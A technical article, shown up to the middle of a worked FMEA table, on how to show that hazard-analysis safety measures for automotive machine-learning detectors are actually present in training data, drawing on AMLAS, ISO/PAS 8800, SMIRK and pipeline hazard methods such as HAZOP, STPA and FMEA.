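# Verifying that safety measures from hazard analysis are present in a machine learning model's data

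## Why some safety measures have to be carried out in data

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, with a judgement of how serious each one is. Engineers then take safety measures to prevent or reduce these hazards, such as lowering the top speed or adding a second sensor. If part of the system learns its behaviour from training data, some measures can only be carried out by changing that data, for example by adding pictures of half-hidden pedestrians or setting a stricter rule for drawing boxes around road signs. Somebody then has to show that the measure is in place, and it is not obvious what evidence would show this.

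*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a long illustrative example in which the hazard is a car missing a stop sign and entering a junction at speed. The stop-sign detector in the example is a neural network that draws a box around each object in frames from the car's video camera and labels the object, so that the car can stop in time.

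Suppose a machine learning model that detects signs misses those partly covered by a branch. In conventional software, a programmer would find and correct the faulty rule, and a reviewer could read the corrected lines. The detector's code has no rule about signs. It combines pixel values with stored numbers called weights, and the same code would detect cats if its weights had been learned from other examples.

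To train a model, developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is the right answer for it. They assume that some unknown function f produced the answers, so that y = f(x), and look for a function h that approximates f. Training adjusts h's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the right ones. One high-definition frame contains about 6.2 million values (1920 × 1080 pixels in three colour channels), which partly explains why developers don't write f by hand.

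So the fix for the covered signs is to add more correctly labelled pictures of covered signs and train the model again. Retraining changes a great many weights, and no single one of them is the fix. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) state in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that, for most kinds of AI system, neither inspecting the model nor using formal methods can determine whether it fulfils its safety requirements. There are partial exceptions. Paterson and colleagues describe mathematical proofs that small disturbances to an image will not change a network's output, but they add that the techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

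Many safety measures can be implemented outside the data. Skoglund and colleagues study a learned estimator of battery charge and add a simple conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous readings. They note that the learned component still has some safety requirements of its own unless the monitor can step in for every way it can fail. That condition can easily go unmet. A monitor could detect a missed stop sign, for example, only if it had another source of information about the sign, such as a map or a second detector.

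### The basic terms

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as the car failing to stop. A safety requirement is something the system, or one part of it, must do to keep the hazard acceptably under control. In the stop-sign example, one requirement is that the detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The detector is the learned component, the part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. A label is the right answer attached to an example, which for this detector is a box and the name of an object.

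The data pipeline between the camera and the model runs from collection through filtering, labelling, splitting and augmentation (making altered or artificial examples) to the batches used in training. Each step can change what the model learns from. The images in the stop-sign example come from Germany, so the developers must filter out signs that do not exist on British roads. They also merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class, discard surplus speed-limit signs, and add synthetic images because the collection has too few images of heavy rain.

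*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its developers published a complete safety case for its learned component. SMIRK is useful as a worked example of method, but a system from 2022 doesn't show how well current detectors perform. Its operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team used scripts to generate images from eight simulated people and five plain shapes, then divided the images into three separate sets.

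| Set | Use | Contents in SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | The model learns from the training split; developers use the validation data to guide their choices while building it | Casually dressed man, business-casual woman, businessman; cylinders |
| Internal test data | Developers test the models they have built | Casually dressed woman, business-casual man; spheres, cones |
| Verification data | Independent testers examine the model before release | Businesswoman, child, construction worker; cubes, pyramids |

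Verification means checking that something meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that it suits its real use, including whether the requirements were the right ones. For example, checking that a dataset has the required number of images of partly covered signs is verification. Driving through the target city in winter and finding that snow also covers signs, a case no requirement mentions, is validation. Borg and colleagues explain that in automotive practice, verification often means testing the hazardous scenarios developers already know about, and validation means searching for unknown ones.

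Dataset terminology doesn't follow this distinction. "Validation data" is the part of the development data that developers use for tuning, and "verification data" is used to verify the model, not the data. "Data validation", in the method of Paterson and colleagues, includes checking a dataset against its written requirements, which is verification in the sense above. Anyone who reads that a dataset "has been validated" should find out which check took place.

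Four documents supply most of the framework:

- ISO 26262 covers functional safety in road vehicles, that is, hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, because the function as designed is not good enough for the conditions it meets.
- ISO/PAS 8800, in full ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI, with a life cycle for datasets among its contents, and leaves hazard analysis to the engineering of the whole vehicle.
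- AMLAS, the University of York method that Paterson and colleagues present, leads in six stages to a safety case for a learned component: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component is acceptably safe.

### Training data as a specification

In ordinary safety-related software, engineers refine requirements in two steps. High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements state how, often down to pseudo-code or formulae, so that the programmer has nothing left to guess. A learned component has no written low-level requirements for its behaviour. For example, nobody writes down how the detector should recognise a sign. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue that the training data serves as an abstract form of low-level requirements, and they conclude that it needs the same kind of scrutiny.

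They take the checks that DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, applies to low-level requirements and work out what each would mean for data. This turns seven properties of written requirements into nine areas in which developers need confidence. For example, there should be enough data, and it should reflect the intent of the high-level requirement, be unbiased and internally consistent, and cover both normal and abnormal conditions.

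Banks and Ashmore give the fictional example of a drone with a network that decides from acceleration, height and airspeed whether the aircraft has landed. A very smooth landing in the wet can produce readings that look like flight, because reflections distort the laser altimeter's reading and the accelerometers barely register. The recording is still labelled "landing", which contradicts similar recordings labelled as flight. Reviewers might well notice two written requirements that contradicted each other like this, but in a dataset the contradiction is harder to find because it is one recording among very many. Relabelling may not fix it, since the inputs may not contain enough information to tell the cases apart. If they don't, Banks and Ashmore suggest a redesign, perhaps with another sensor. The data also needs examples of failed sensors, such as an altimeter stuck at 100 feet while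 every other instrument indicates a landing, and few operators would stage those with a real aircraft.

Treating data as a specification is a good guide to where an assessor should look, but it doesn't fully describe what a specification does. Banks and Ashmore observe that behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. In the stop-sign example, training involves chance, so the developers obtain many different models. Several satisfy the safety requirements, and the developers choose among them by weighing missed signs against false alarms. A written specification can also permit several programs, but a reader can at least see what it leaves open.

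Some of a model's behaviour may come from data that the project never examined. Paterson and colleagues started their detector from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, to save time and computing. The data used to train the truck's network is therefore part of the detector's "specification" too. Evidence about the older network does not simply carry over to the detector. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that such further training changes the weights and so respecifies the behaviour, which makes earlier proofs obsolete.

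A more fundamental limit of data is that nobody specifies how the model should generalise from the examples to new images. Five hundred pictures of stop signs partly hidden by branches may teach a network to recognise a partly visible sign. But if the dataset contains few such branches without a sign, the network may instead learn to associate branches at a certain height with stop signs. Both lessons fit the examples and give different results only on new images. Similarly, SMIRK's development data contains three adults and no child, so its pedestrian detector has to generalise to children from other figures. Banks and Ashmore accept this lack of specification as part of using machine learning, because if developers could specify the exact behaviour they wanted, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related job.

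### Four claims about a data measure

"We added data for that hazard" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

1. The analysis found the right measure.
2. The data requirement expresses that measure.
3. The data the model learned from meets the requirement.
4. The measure reduced the hazard.

A data measure is *implemented* when the third claim is true. This definition is deliberately narrow, so that whether a measure was implemented is a factual question, separate from whether it was wise or effective.

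In the stop-sign example, finding the right safety measure means establishing that branches covering the signs cause the misses, rather than low sun or a fault in the braking logic. The wording of the measure also matters. The example describes three levels of obscuration (none, 10% and 50%), and a dataset can satisfy a requirement built on those levels without including any sign that is 80% hidden. Finding out whether the hazard shrank requires testing the trained model, and then the car.

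Counting images across a whole dataset can mislead a reviewer about what is in the training data, as SMIRK shows. One of its data requirements calls for images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The dataset meets this requirement, which covers training and testing data together. Borg and colleagues put different simulated people in each set because the images vary so little that they did not want the same figures in more than one. If the hazard analysis had asked for children in the training data, a check of the full dataset would have found thousands of frames with a child in them and passed, even though all of those frames are in the verification data and the model was never trained on them.

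AMLAS separates the claims in roughly the same way. It explicitly assumes that the wider safety process identified the right safety requirements for the component. Its argument about data has one branch for whether the data requirements are sufficient and another for whether the generated data satisfies them. Model tests come later, in a separate stage. They can show that the detector meets its requirements, but not, on their own, that the extra pictures are the reason it does.

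The first and last claims need evidence of their own, as a recall by the self-driving company Waymo shows. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo explained why some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's folding stop sign, or stop arm, was still out. A release in August 2025 had changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users, which sometimes led it to treat the car as being in the bus's way. A team that mistook this for a recognition failure could have ordered more pictures of stop arms and met every data requirement without fixing the cause.

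Waymo instead changed the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. In January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Better training data might have made the question unnecessary, but it would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

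In a statement carried by FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo also described collecting data with the school district on light patterns and conditions. Such recordings can be used for a data measure, but the measure is implemented only when a model has learned from them. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the software remedy had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, it did so because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had declared the remedy fully deployed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

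## From the hazard analysis to safety requirements for the learned component

After the hazard analysis, engineers set safety requirements for the whole vehicle, assign some to the learned component, and restate those as numbers that a test can check. A mistake in any of these steps carries over into the data requirements and can lead to the wrong data measures, and checking the dataset will not reveal it.

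### Searching for hazards and their causes

The usual first step for a road vehicle is a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the method in ISO 26262. Engineers pair a driving situation with a wrong behaviour, such as failing to brake when approaching a stop sign. They rate each pair for severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver or other people could still prevent the harm). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

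Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. They deliberately leave causes out of the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which keeps the number of situations manageable. Rain can make a car more likely to brake too late, but they leave it out of the rating because, in their view, it doesn't change what the collision does to people. A data team with only the HARA would therefore know that missing an obstacle is dangerous, but not that rain matters.

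ISO 21448 requires a second search, which identifies conditions like rain. The standard describes a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour (Patel and Jung, 2026, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*). Low sun behind a stop sign could be one. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), engineers first look for weaknesses in the system's specification or implementation, then for the conditions that expose them. They won't find all of these conditions, and the standard aims to reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*).

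Testing one condition at a time is a poor way to find out which conditions matter. Werling and colleagues show this with a simulated example in which four factors might affect how far away a sensor detects a car partly blocking the lane: the blocking car's offset, its angle, the approaching car's speed, and rain. One team changes a single factor at a time, keeping the others low, and concludes after 100 runs that the angle probably doesn't matter. Another team tries all 16 combinations in 96 runs and finds that it does. In the formula that generated the data, the angle's effect cancels out exactly at low speed but is large at high speed. A list of single conditions ("rain", "glare") can miss combinations like this, and so can a dataset built from the list.

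The third method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to loss. In an example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a spacecraft's legs vibrate as they unfold, and the vibration produces a touchdown signal. The computer's model then wrongly shows the craft on the ground, so the computer disables the thruster in mid-air. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) notes that many of the causes STPA finds involve no component failure.

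For the stop-sign car, an unsafe control action would be giving no brake command as the car nears a sign. The detector may have missed the sign. But Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, also describes an object database downstream of the detector that has to merge and discard objects because its capacity is finite. If it discards a sign that the detector found, more training pictures won't help. STPA is good for separating these two cases but has been less good for analysing the inside of the detector. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that in every study it surveyed, the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component. Hazard methods can also cover the data pipeline, but only if analysts choose to include it.

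### From missed signs to missed frames

Hawkins's derivation starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the expected number of stop signs in that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the system architect then works out how many of those frames must contain a detection for the car to respond safely.

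Hawkins publishes none of the figures in between, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the safety team tolerates 0.001 missed signs per 1,000 miles, or one per million miles, and the car meets 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles. Then it may miss at most

0.001 ÷ 100 = 0.00001,

or one sign in 100,000. Suppose also that the camera delivers five usable frames before the car must start to brake, and that a detection in any one of them is enough.

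The published result is three safety requirements:

- SR1: the component must meet the detection rate given earlier, 95% of frames within 80 metres, with each sign in its correct location. The distance has to allow for the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.
- SR2: the component must not report stop signs that aren't there, because a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision or make other drivers overtake suddenly.
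- SR3: the component must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, because a misplaced sign may appear to apply to the wrong traffic.

SR2's wording, that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", is ambiguous. Read literally, it could permit false detections in 98% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the detector should correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. Even then, at 10 frames per second (again an illustrative figure), the detector could produce up to 360 false detections an hour, so SR2 only makes sense if a later component ignores brief ones.

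SR1 has a deeper problem. With a 5% chance of a miss in each frame, and misses that are independent of one another, the probability of missing all five frames is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. That is comfortably below the illustrative limit of one in 100,000. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector either finds a sign in every frame or in none, the probability is 5%. With 100 signs per 1,000 miles, the first figure means one missed sign every 32 million miles and the second means one every 200 miles. Both detectors satisfy SR1.

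Misses in consecutive frames are neither fully independent nor fully correlated, but there is good reason to expect strong correlation, because a branch that covers a sign in one frame still covers it a tenth of a second later. The internal tests of SMIRK reported by Borg and colleagues provide a rough check. The pedestrian detector missed 173 pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 3 of the 101,564 windows of five consecutive frames would have contained two or more of them. The team counted 216 such windows, roughly 70 times as many.

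Correlation also affects how much a test can prove, since 1,000 frames of one sign are much weaker evidence than one frame each of 1,000 signs. Patel and Jung encountered this problem when testing a detector that finds cars in laser scans. They chose a cut-off for rejecting uncertain detections in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it kept the share of wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain. Some cut-offs failed in rain and at long distance when they counted frames as independent. Because frames from the same recording are dependent, they also had to count whole recordings, and neither of two well-known public datasets (KITTI and nuScenes) had enough recordings to show that any limit was met.

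A team can repair SR1 by adding a per-sign requirement, for example that the detector may miss no more than one sign in 100,000 in every usable frame of that sign. This is much harder to demonstrate. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability as (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), so the team would need about 100,000 independent encounters without a miss. But the per-sign requirement shows an assessor this difficulty, and it gives the data team a better target, the signs that the detector misses in every frame.

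### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next turns SR1 to SR3 into requirements that machine learning developers can use. The first, MLR1, requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for detecting a stop sign.

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers choose the cut-off above which a box is kept. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. A box is correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision summarises precision across the whole range of recall as a number between 0 and 1, and mean average precision (mAP) averages this over the object classes.

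Because this one number reflects missed signs, false detections and position, a detector can score well on it while failing one of the three requirements. SMIRK's detector had an average precision of 0.994 on its internal test images. But it found only 78% of pedestrians in the 778 images with occlusion, which Borg and colleagues define as the pedestrian's box touching the edge of the picture. These images make up 0.6% of the set but account for 169 of the detector's 191 misses.

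A separate score for the occluded images would not have helped much, because average precision on them was still 0.92. That would pass MLR1's threshold, even though a detector that misses 22% of its targets falls well short of SR1's 95%. Average precision can be high despite these misses because it also counts pedestrians that the detector would find only at lower cut-offs, while SMIRK uses a single fixed cut-off.

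Position is even harder to judge from the score, because IoU measures overlap in the picture and SR3 is in metres. For example, a sign 80 metres away might be 14 pixels wide. A box of 13 by 13 pixels inside the true one has a good IoU of 0.86, but if the car calculates distance from the size of the box alone, it will place the sign about 6 metres too far away, five times the error that SR3 allows. Hawkins states that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold against SR1, SR2 and SR3, with distances calculated from the video, but the example doesn't include the calculation. It is safer to test all three requirements separately and use mAP to compare models.

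The second requirement, MLR2, extends MLR1 to a list of conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels produce 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible. MLR2 requires the score to hold "over" the features and ranges, which leaves open whether it must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average. An average could again hide failures on covered signs. Patel and Jung conclude that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence for another only after a test in that other condition, which favours the stricter reading. If the detector fails in thick fog, for example, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the detector's developers to report this to the team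 responsible for the whole vehicle. That team may decide that the car shouldn't drive in thick fog, which is often cheaper than collecting more data.

### Where the first number comes from

Everything above depends on the permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes such a number. It assumes that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and assign them to the AI component. They say this assumption is false for cars that drive themselves while the driver looks away (level 3 on the industry's scale of automation). ISO 26262 uses a table to determine an integrity level, without explicitly calculating a tolerable failure rate. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the risk but is vague about how.

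The stop-sign example supports them, because Hawkins attributes the permissible number of misses to an analysis in line with ISO 26262 but doesn't show the analysis. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) survey the field in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They find little work that derives such requirements systematically, and they note that AMLAS itself lacks detailed guidance on how to define them.

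What Werling and colleagues offer instead is a calculation that starts from injuries. For a short-lived situation:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of the wrong behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury

They apply it to a car in a traffic jam that comes up behind a vehicle stopped partly in its lane, with figures that they chose for clarity more than realism. The situation arises once in 50 hours, a car that fails to react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the budget for this situation is one fatal crash per billion hours, the permissible probability of failing to react is

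0.000000001 ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.0000005,

or one in two million.

Showing that for a single detector would take about two million encounters without a failure, which is too many for a practical test. The framework therefore uses redundant camera, radar and laser channels, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle. If the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 obstacles in 1,000 trials, and their failures are independent, the estimated probability that at least two of them miss an obstacle is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the combined system as a black box would take around 100 times as many trials to support the same estimate.

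This is the independence assumption from SR1 again, and Werling and colleagues question it because radar and laser sensors can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background. They therefore train the channels on independent datasets (a data measure one would not find by studying a single detector), model the causes that the channels share, and simulate the complete system. In the worked example, the simulated risk is too high. The remedy is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which requires no change to the data.

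The method needs fleet data on how often each situation arises, accident statistics and a good deal of time on a test track. A supplier that builds only the detector may have none of these, but it can still ask the vehicle maker for the failure rate it must meet and the calculation behind it. If there is no calculation, the safety argument should list the failure rate as an assumption.

### Two hazards in SMIRK

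Werling and colleagues believe their objection doesn't apply to driver-assistance systems such as SMIRK, because the driver can step in and engineers can limit how hard the system steers or brakes. SMIRK's analysis supports this for only one of the two hazards the team identified in a HARA workshop. Missing a pedestrian has very high severity, but controllability is also high because the driver can brake. "Ghost braking", which is emergency braking with no pedestrian in the way, has high severity and very low controllability because the driver can't counteract it. SMIRK always brakes at full power, so a limit on braking force doesn't help either.

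The team gave each kind of error its own number, which makes a broken requirement easier to spot than it would be in a single score:

| Error | Stop-sign example | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Detected in 95% of frames within 80 m | 93% accuracy within 80 m; at most 7% missed within 50 m; at most one miss in five frames, in 99% of sequences |
| False detection | None in more than 99% of frames (probable meaning) | At most 0.1% per image within 80 m |
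| Wrong position | Within 1.2 m | Within 50 cm |
| Slow output | No figure | At least 10 frames per second |

However, few of SMIRK's numbers come from its own hazards. The 93% is from an example in the AMLAS guidance, though the team checked that it worked for SMIRK. The team adapted several others from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which allowed one miss in five frames because the next component in its system ignored single-frame changes. That system's camera took 30 frames a second, while SMIRK's takes 10. At top speed, the vehicle travels about 0.6 metres during a missed frame in the earlier system and 1.9 metres in SMIRK.

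Borrowed numbers can also contain errors. Gauerhof and colleagues require detection at 50 metres because a car travelling at 60 km/h, and losing 20 km/h each second, would need about that distance to stop. At that constant rate, it would stop in 25 metres. This error makes the requirement stricter than necessary, but an assessor who repeats such calculations will sometimes find an error that makes a requirement too weak.

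A requirement can also change between the specification and the test. SMIRK's specification allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but its results are reported against a limit of 3%. On the verification data, the complete component's rate was 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit but above the specified 1%.

Reducing one of the two hazards can also increase the other. To prevent ghost braking, the team required the component to reject input that doesn't resemble the training data, and added a second network (part of what they call a safety cage) to do it. Within 80 metres on the verification data, this cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Over 90% of the additional misses were images of adult men, and the only man in the verification data is a construction worker, a figure that doesn't appear in the training data. The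 component still met its limit for misses, but with a requirement like this one, the car may not brake for any kind of pedestrian that the developers leave out of the training data.

Not every false detection in the test results would cause ghost braking, either. The scoring counts a box as false if it overlaps the true one by less than half, so a badly drawn box around a real child counts as an error even though braking would be right. Error types should therefore be defined by what the car does.

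### What the data team needs

The hazard analysis should give the data team a list of conditions, with the error that matters in each and its severity. Severity is easily overlooked when the team turns this list into data requirements. Werling and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800, unlike ISO 26262, does not vary its recommended methods with the integrity level, so the team has to decide where to collect more examples or check labels more strictly. Severity also depends on the situation, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed-limit sign matters less on an empty motorway than on a busy one.

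Such a list for the two systems could begin as follows. The severities for the stop-sign car are illustrative because Hawkins publishes no ratings.

| System | Condition | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign car | Sign covered or damaged; rain, fog, glare or darkness, alone and combined | Sign missed in all usable frames | Very high: car enters a junction at speed |
| Stop-sign car | Tree or advertising board that resembles a sign | False detection that lasts long enough to cause braking | High: rear-end collision |
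| Stop-sign car | Sign meant for other traffic, such as vehicles leaving a motorway | Position wrong by more than 1.2 m | High: sudden needless braking |
| SMIRK | Pedestrian at the edge of the picture, or unlike those in the training data | Missed pedestrian | Very high, but the driver can brake |
| SMIRK | Another object on a collision course, such as a traffic cone | Ghost braking | High, and the driver cannot counteract it |

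## Finding the ways a data pipeline can defeat a safety measure

Suppose a team records 10,000 more night and heavy-rain images because of a hazard analysis of a car with a pedestrian detector. Steps between the camera and the model can still discard or change those images, usually for sensible reasons, and nobody thinks of a step like a blur filter as a safety decision. To find such steps, the team does a second analysis, this time of the pipeline instead of the vehicle. They look for dataset insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of a dataset that could make the learned component break a safety requirement.

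When a pipeline drops a safety measure, the loss is hard to notice. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes data-preparation software as the most fragile in the pipeline. It relies on unstated assumptions about the data, and developers often treat it as throwaway code and test it poorly. A mistake there can go unnoticed because the final result still looks plausible. If the pipeline drops the night images, for example, the detector will still train normally and score well on a test set of mostly daytime pictures.

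### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

Anyone who claims to follow ISO/PAS 8800 must do this analysis. According to Hawkins, developers must define a lifecycle for their datasets, from gathering the data to maintaining it. The lifecycle must let them revise the data when a safety requirement changes or the deployed system exposes a gap. As part of it, they must look for possible dataset insufficiencies, find the root causes, and judge whether each could violate a safety requirement. They then write countermeasures into the dataset requirements and link those to the AI safety requirements.

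The root cause determines the countermeasure. "Too few night images" is an insufficiency, and its root cause may be a filter that removes images below a brightness threshold. A team that doesn't look for the root cause will record more night images, and the filter will delete many of those too.

The lifecycle requires documented evidence for the safety analyses, so an assessor can ask to see the safety analysis of the dataset as well as the dataset itself. Hawkins's stop-sign example includes data requirements and checks on them but no worked safety analysis of the dataset, so a team using it as a template has to add one.

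*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that the analysis should cover the dataset's requirements, design and implementation, and lists nine properties to check, including completeness, independence and representativeness. One of the paper's examples shows why the requirements need analysing. The requirement limits annotated pedestrians to those at most 70% covered, so a sample at 70.1% fails the test. If a hazard analysis had called for heavily covered pedestrians, a dataset that met this requirement would contain none who were more than 70% covered, the hardest ones to detect.

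*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that data pipelines feeding perception models need safety scrutiny even when they are rated "QM" under ISO 26262, meaning they have no integrity level. Its example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and that mistakes a similar road nearby for a motorway. The paper's ISO 26262 hazard analysis rates this error QM because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the error still needs a risk assessment because it could injure people and the driver might not correct it in time.

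### Four methods on one pipeline

In an illustrative pipeline for the pedestrian detector, the team requests images and crews record them. A filter discards poor frames, and a deduplication step discards near-copies. Annotators draw boxes around pedestrians, a script deletes boxes below a minimum size, and a sampler picks images for each training batch.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts write down what each step should do and then apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to it. At the filter, "less" could mean that fewer dark frames come out than went in. At the labelling step, "no" could mean that a pedestrian has no box because the annotator could barely see the person. At the recording step, "wrong" could mean that a crew films drizzle and logs it as heavy rain.

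At the training step, the guideword "as well as" points to a less obvious possible problem with image mix-up, which Hawkins's developers use to train a model on blends of two images. If 5% of the images show night and the software pairs images at random, 95% of the night images will reach the model blended with a daytime one. Somebody should test whether this matters.

HAZOP doesn't need a list of known failures, so it is useful early on. But it takes a lot of labour and expert judgement, and it doesn't rank what it finds. The lists can also get very long. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of 1,470 hazards for computer vision.

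Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event, such as "the model trained on too few pedestrians at night", and works down to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient on their own, such as crews that recorded too little, a filter that removed too much, or a sampler that did not select the new images. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, such as a filter that removes night frames and a check that fails to detect the removal.

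The tree is good at exposing checks that depend on each other. Suppose the filter goes wrong in one dataset release out of ten, and two checks each miss such a fault one time in five. If the checks are independent, the probability of a bad release getting through is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004.

If both checks rely on the same day-or-night tag and always miss the same faults, the probability of an undetected fault is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, five times as high as if the checks missed faults independently. A fault tree can't find an event that nobody thought to put at the top.

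An STPA of the pipeline treats its people and tools as controllers of the dataset. For each instruction a controller gives, analysts consider what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. They also look for missing feedback. In the pedestrian example, the annotation manager may tell annotators to skip any image they are unsure about. If nobody tells the safety engineer how many images were skipped, the engineer will keep believing the measure is in place.

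Few studies have used STPA this way. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* surveys 31 papers and finds only two that modelled the development process as well as the finished system. It proposes DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that adds control loops for data preparation and training.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three real AI systems. One was a Dutch project to predict sepsis in premature babies, where the controllers included the data collection team, the data processing team and the manager of the hospital database. The paper identified an unsafe action in which the processing team chose the wrong clinical variables. It also repeatedly found missing feedback between teams across the three systems. Model developers often work with a dataset that another group collected and processed earlier, and have no way to tell that group about problems with it.

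*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports earlier findings that STPA takes too long for rapid development and that developers often lack the expertise to use it. STPA also produces many scenarios but does not prioritize them.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine the pipeline one step at a time. For each way a step can fail, they record the effect, the cause and the existing controls. They score severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. The result is a table with a clear action in every row, which is probably why safety engineers like it. Because each row covers one failure, FMEA can miss combinations of failures.

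*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) is a rare direct comparison of FMEA and STPA. It applies both to the six filtering steps that Google published for the training data of Parti, an image generator. FMEA produced 22 failure modes, including six in which a filter removed too little and six in which a filter removed too much. For example, a filter for non-English text could delete new English words used by particular social groups. STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions and found many of the same filter problems. Only STPA found that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. FMEA did not list this problem because no filtering step had failed.

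### A worked FMEA for night and heavy-rain images

The table applies FMEA to the measure "add night and heavy-rain images".

| Failure | Effect | Detection | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filter drops dark frames | Fewer night images, with the darkest missing | Count images in each condition before and after the filter | Separate thresholds for day and night; a person reviews a sample of rejected frames |
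| Deduplication removes rare near-copies | Two frames of a dark road look alike, and the one with a pedestrian is lost | Inspect a sample of deleted night and rain frames | Stricter definition of a copy for these conditions |
| Minimum box size deletes distant pedestrians | Model learns that distant pedestrians are background | Count deleted boxes by distance and condition | Derive the minimum from the required detection distance; leave smaller pedestrians out of the loss calculation |
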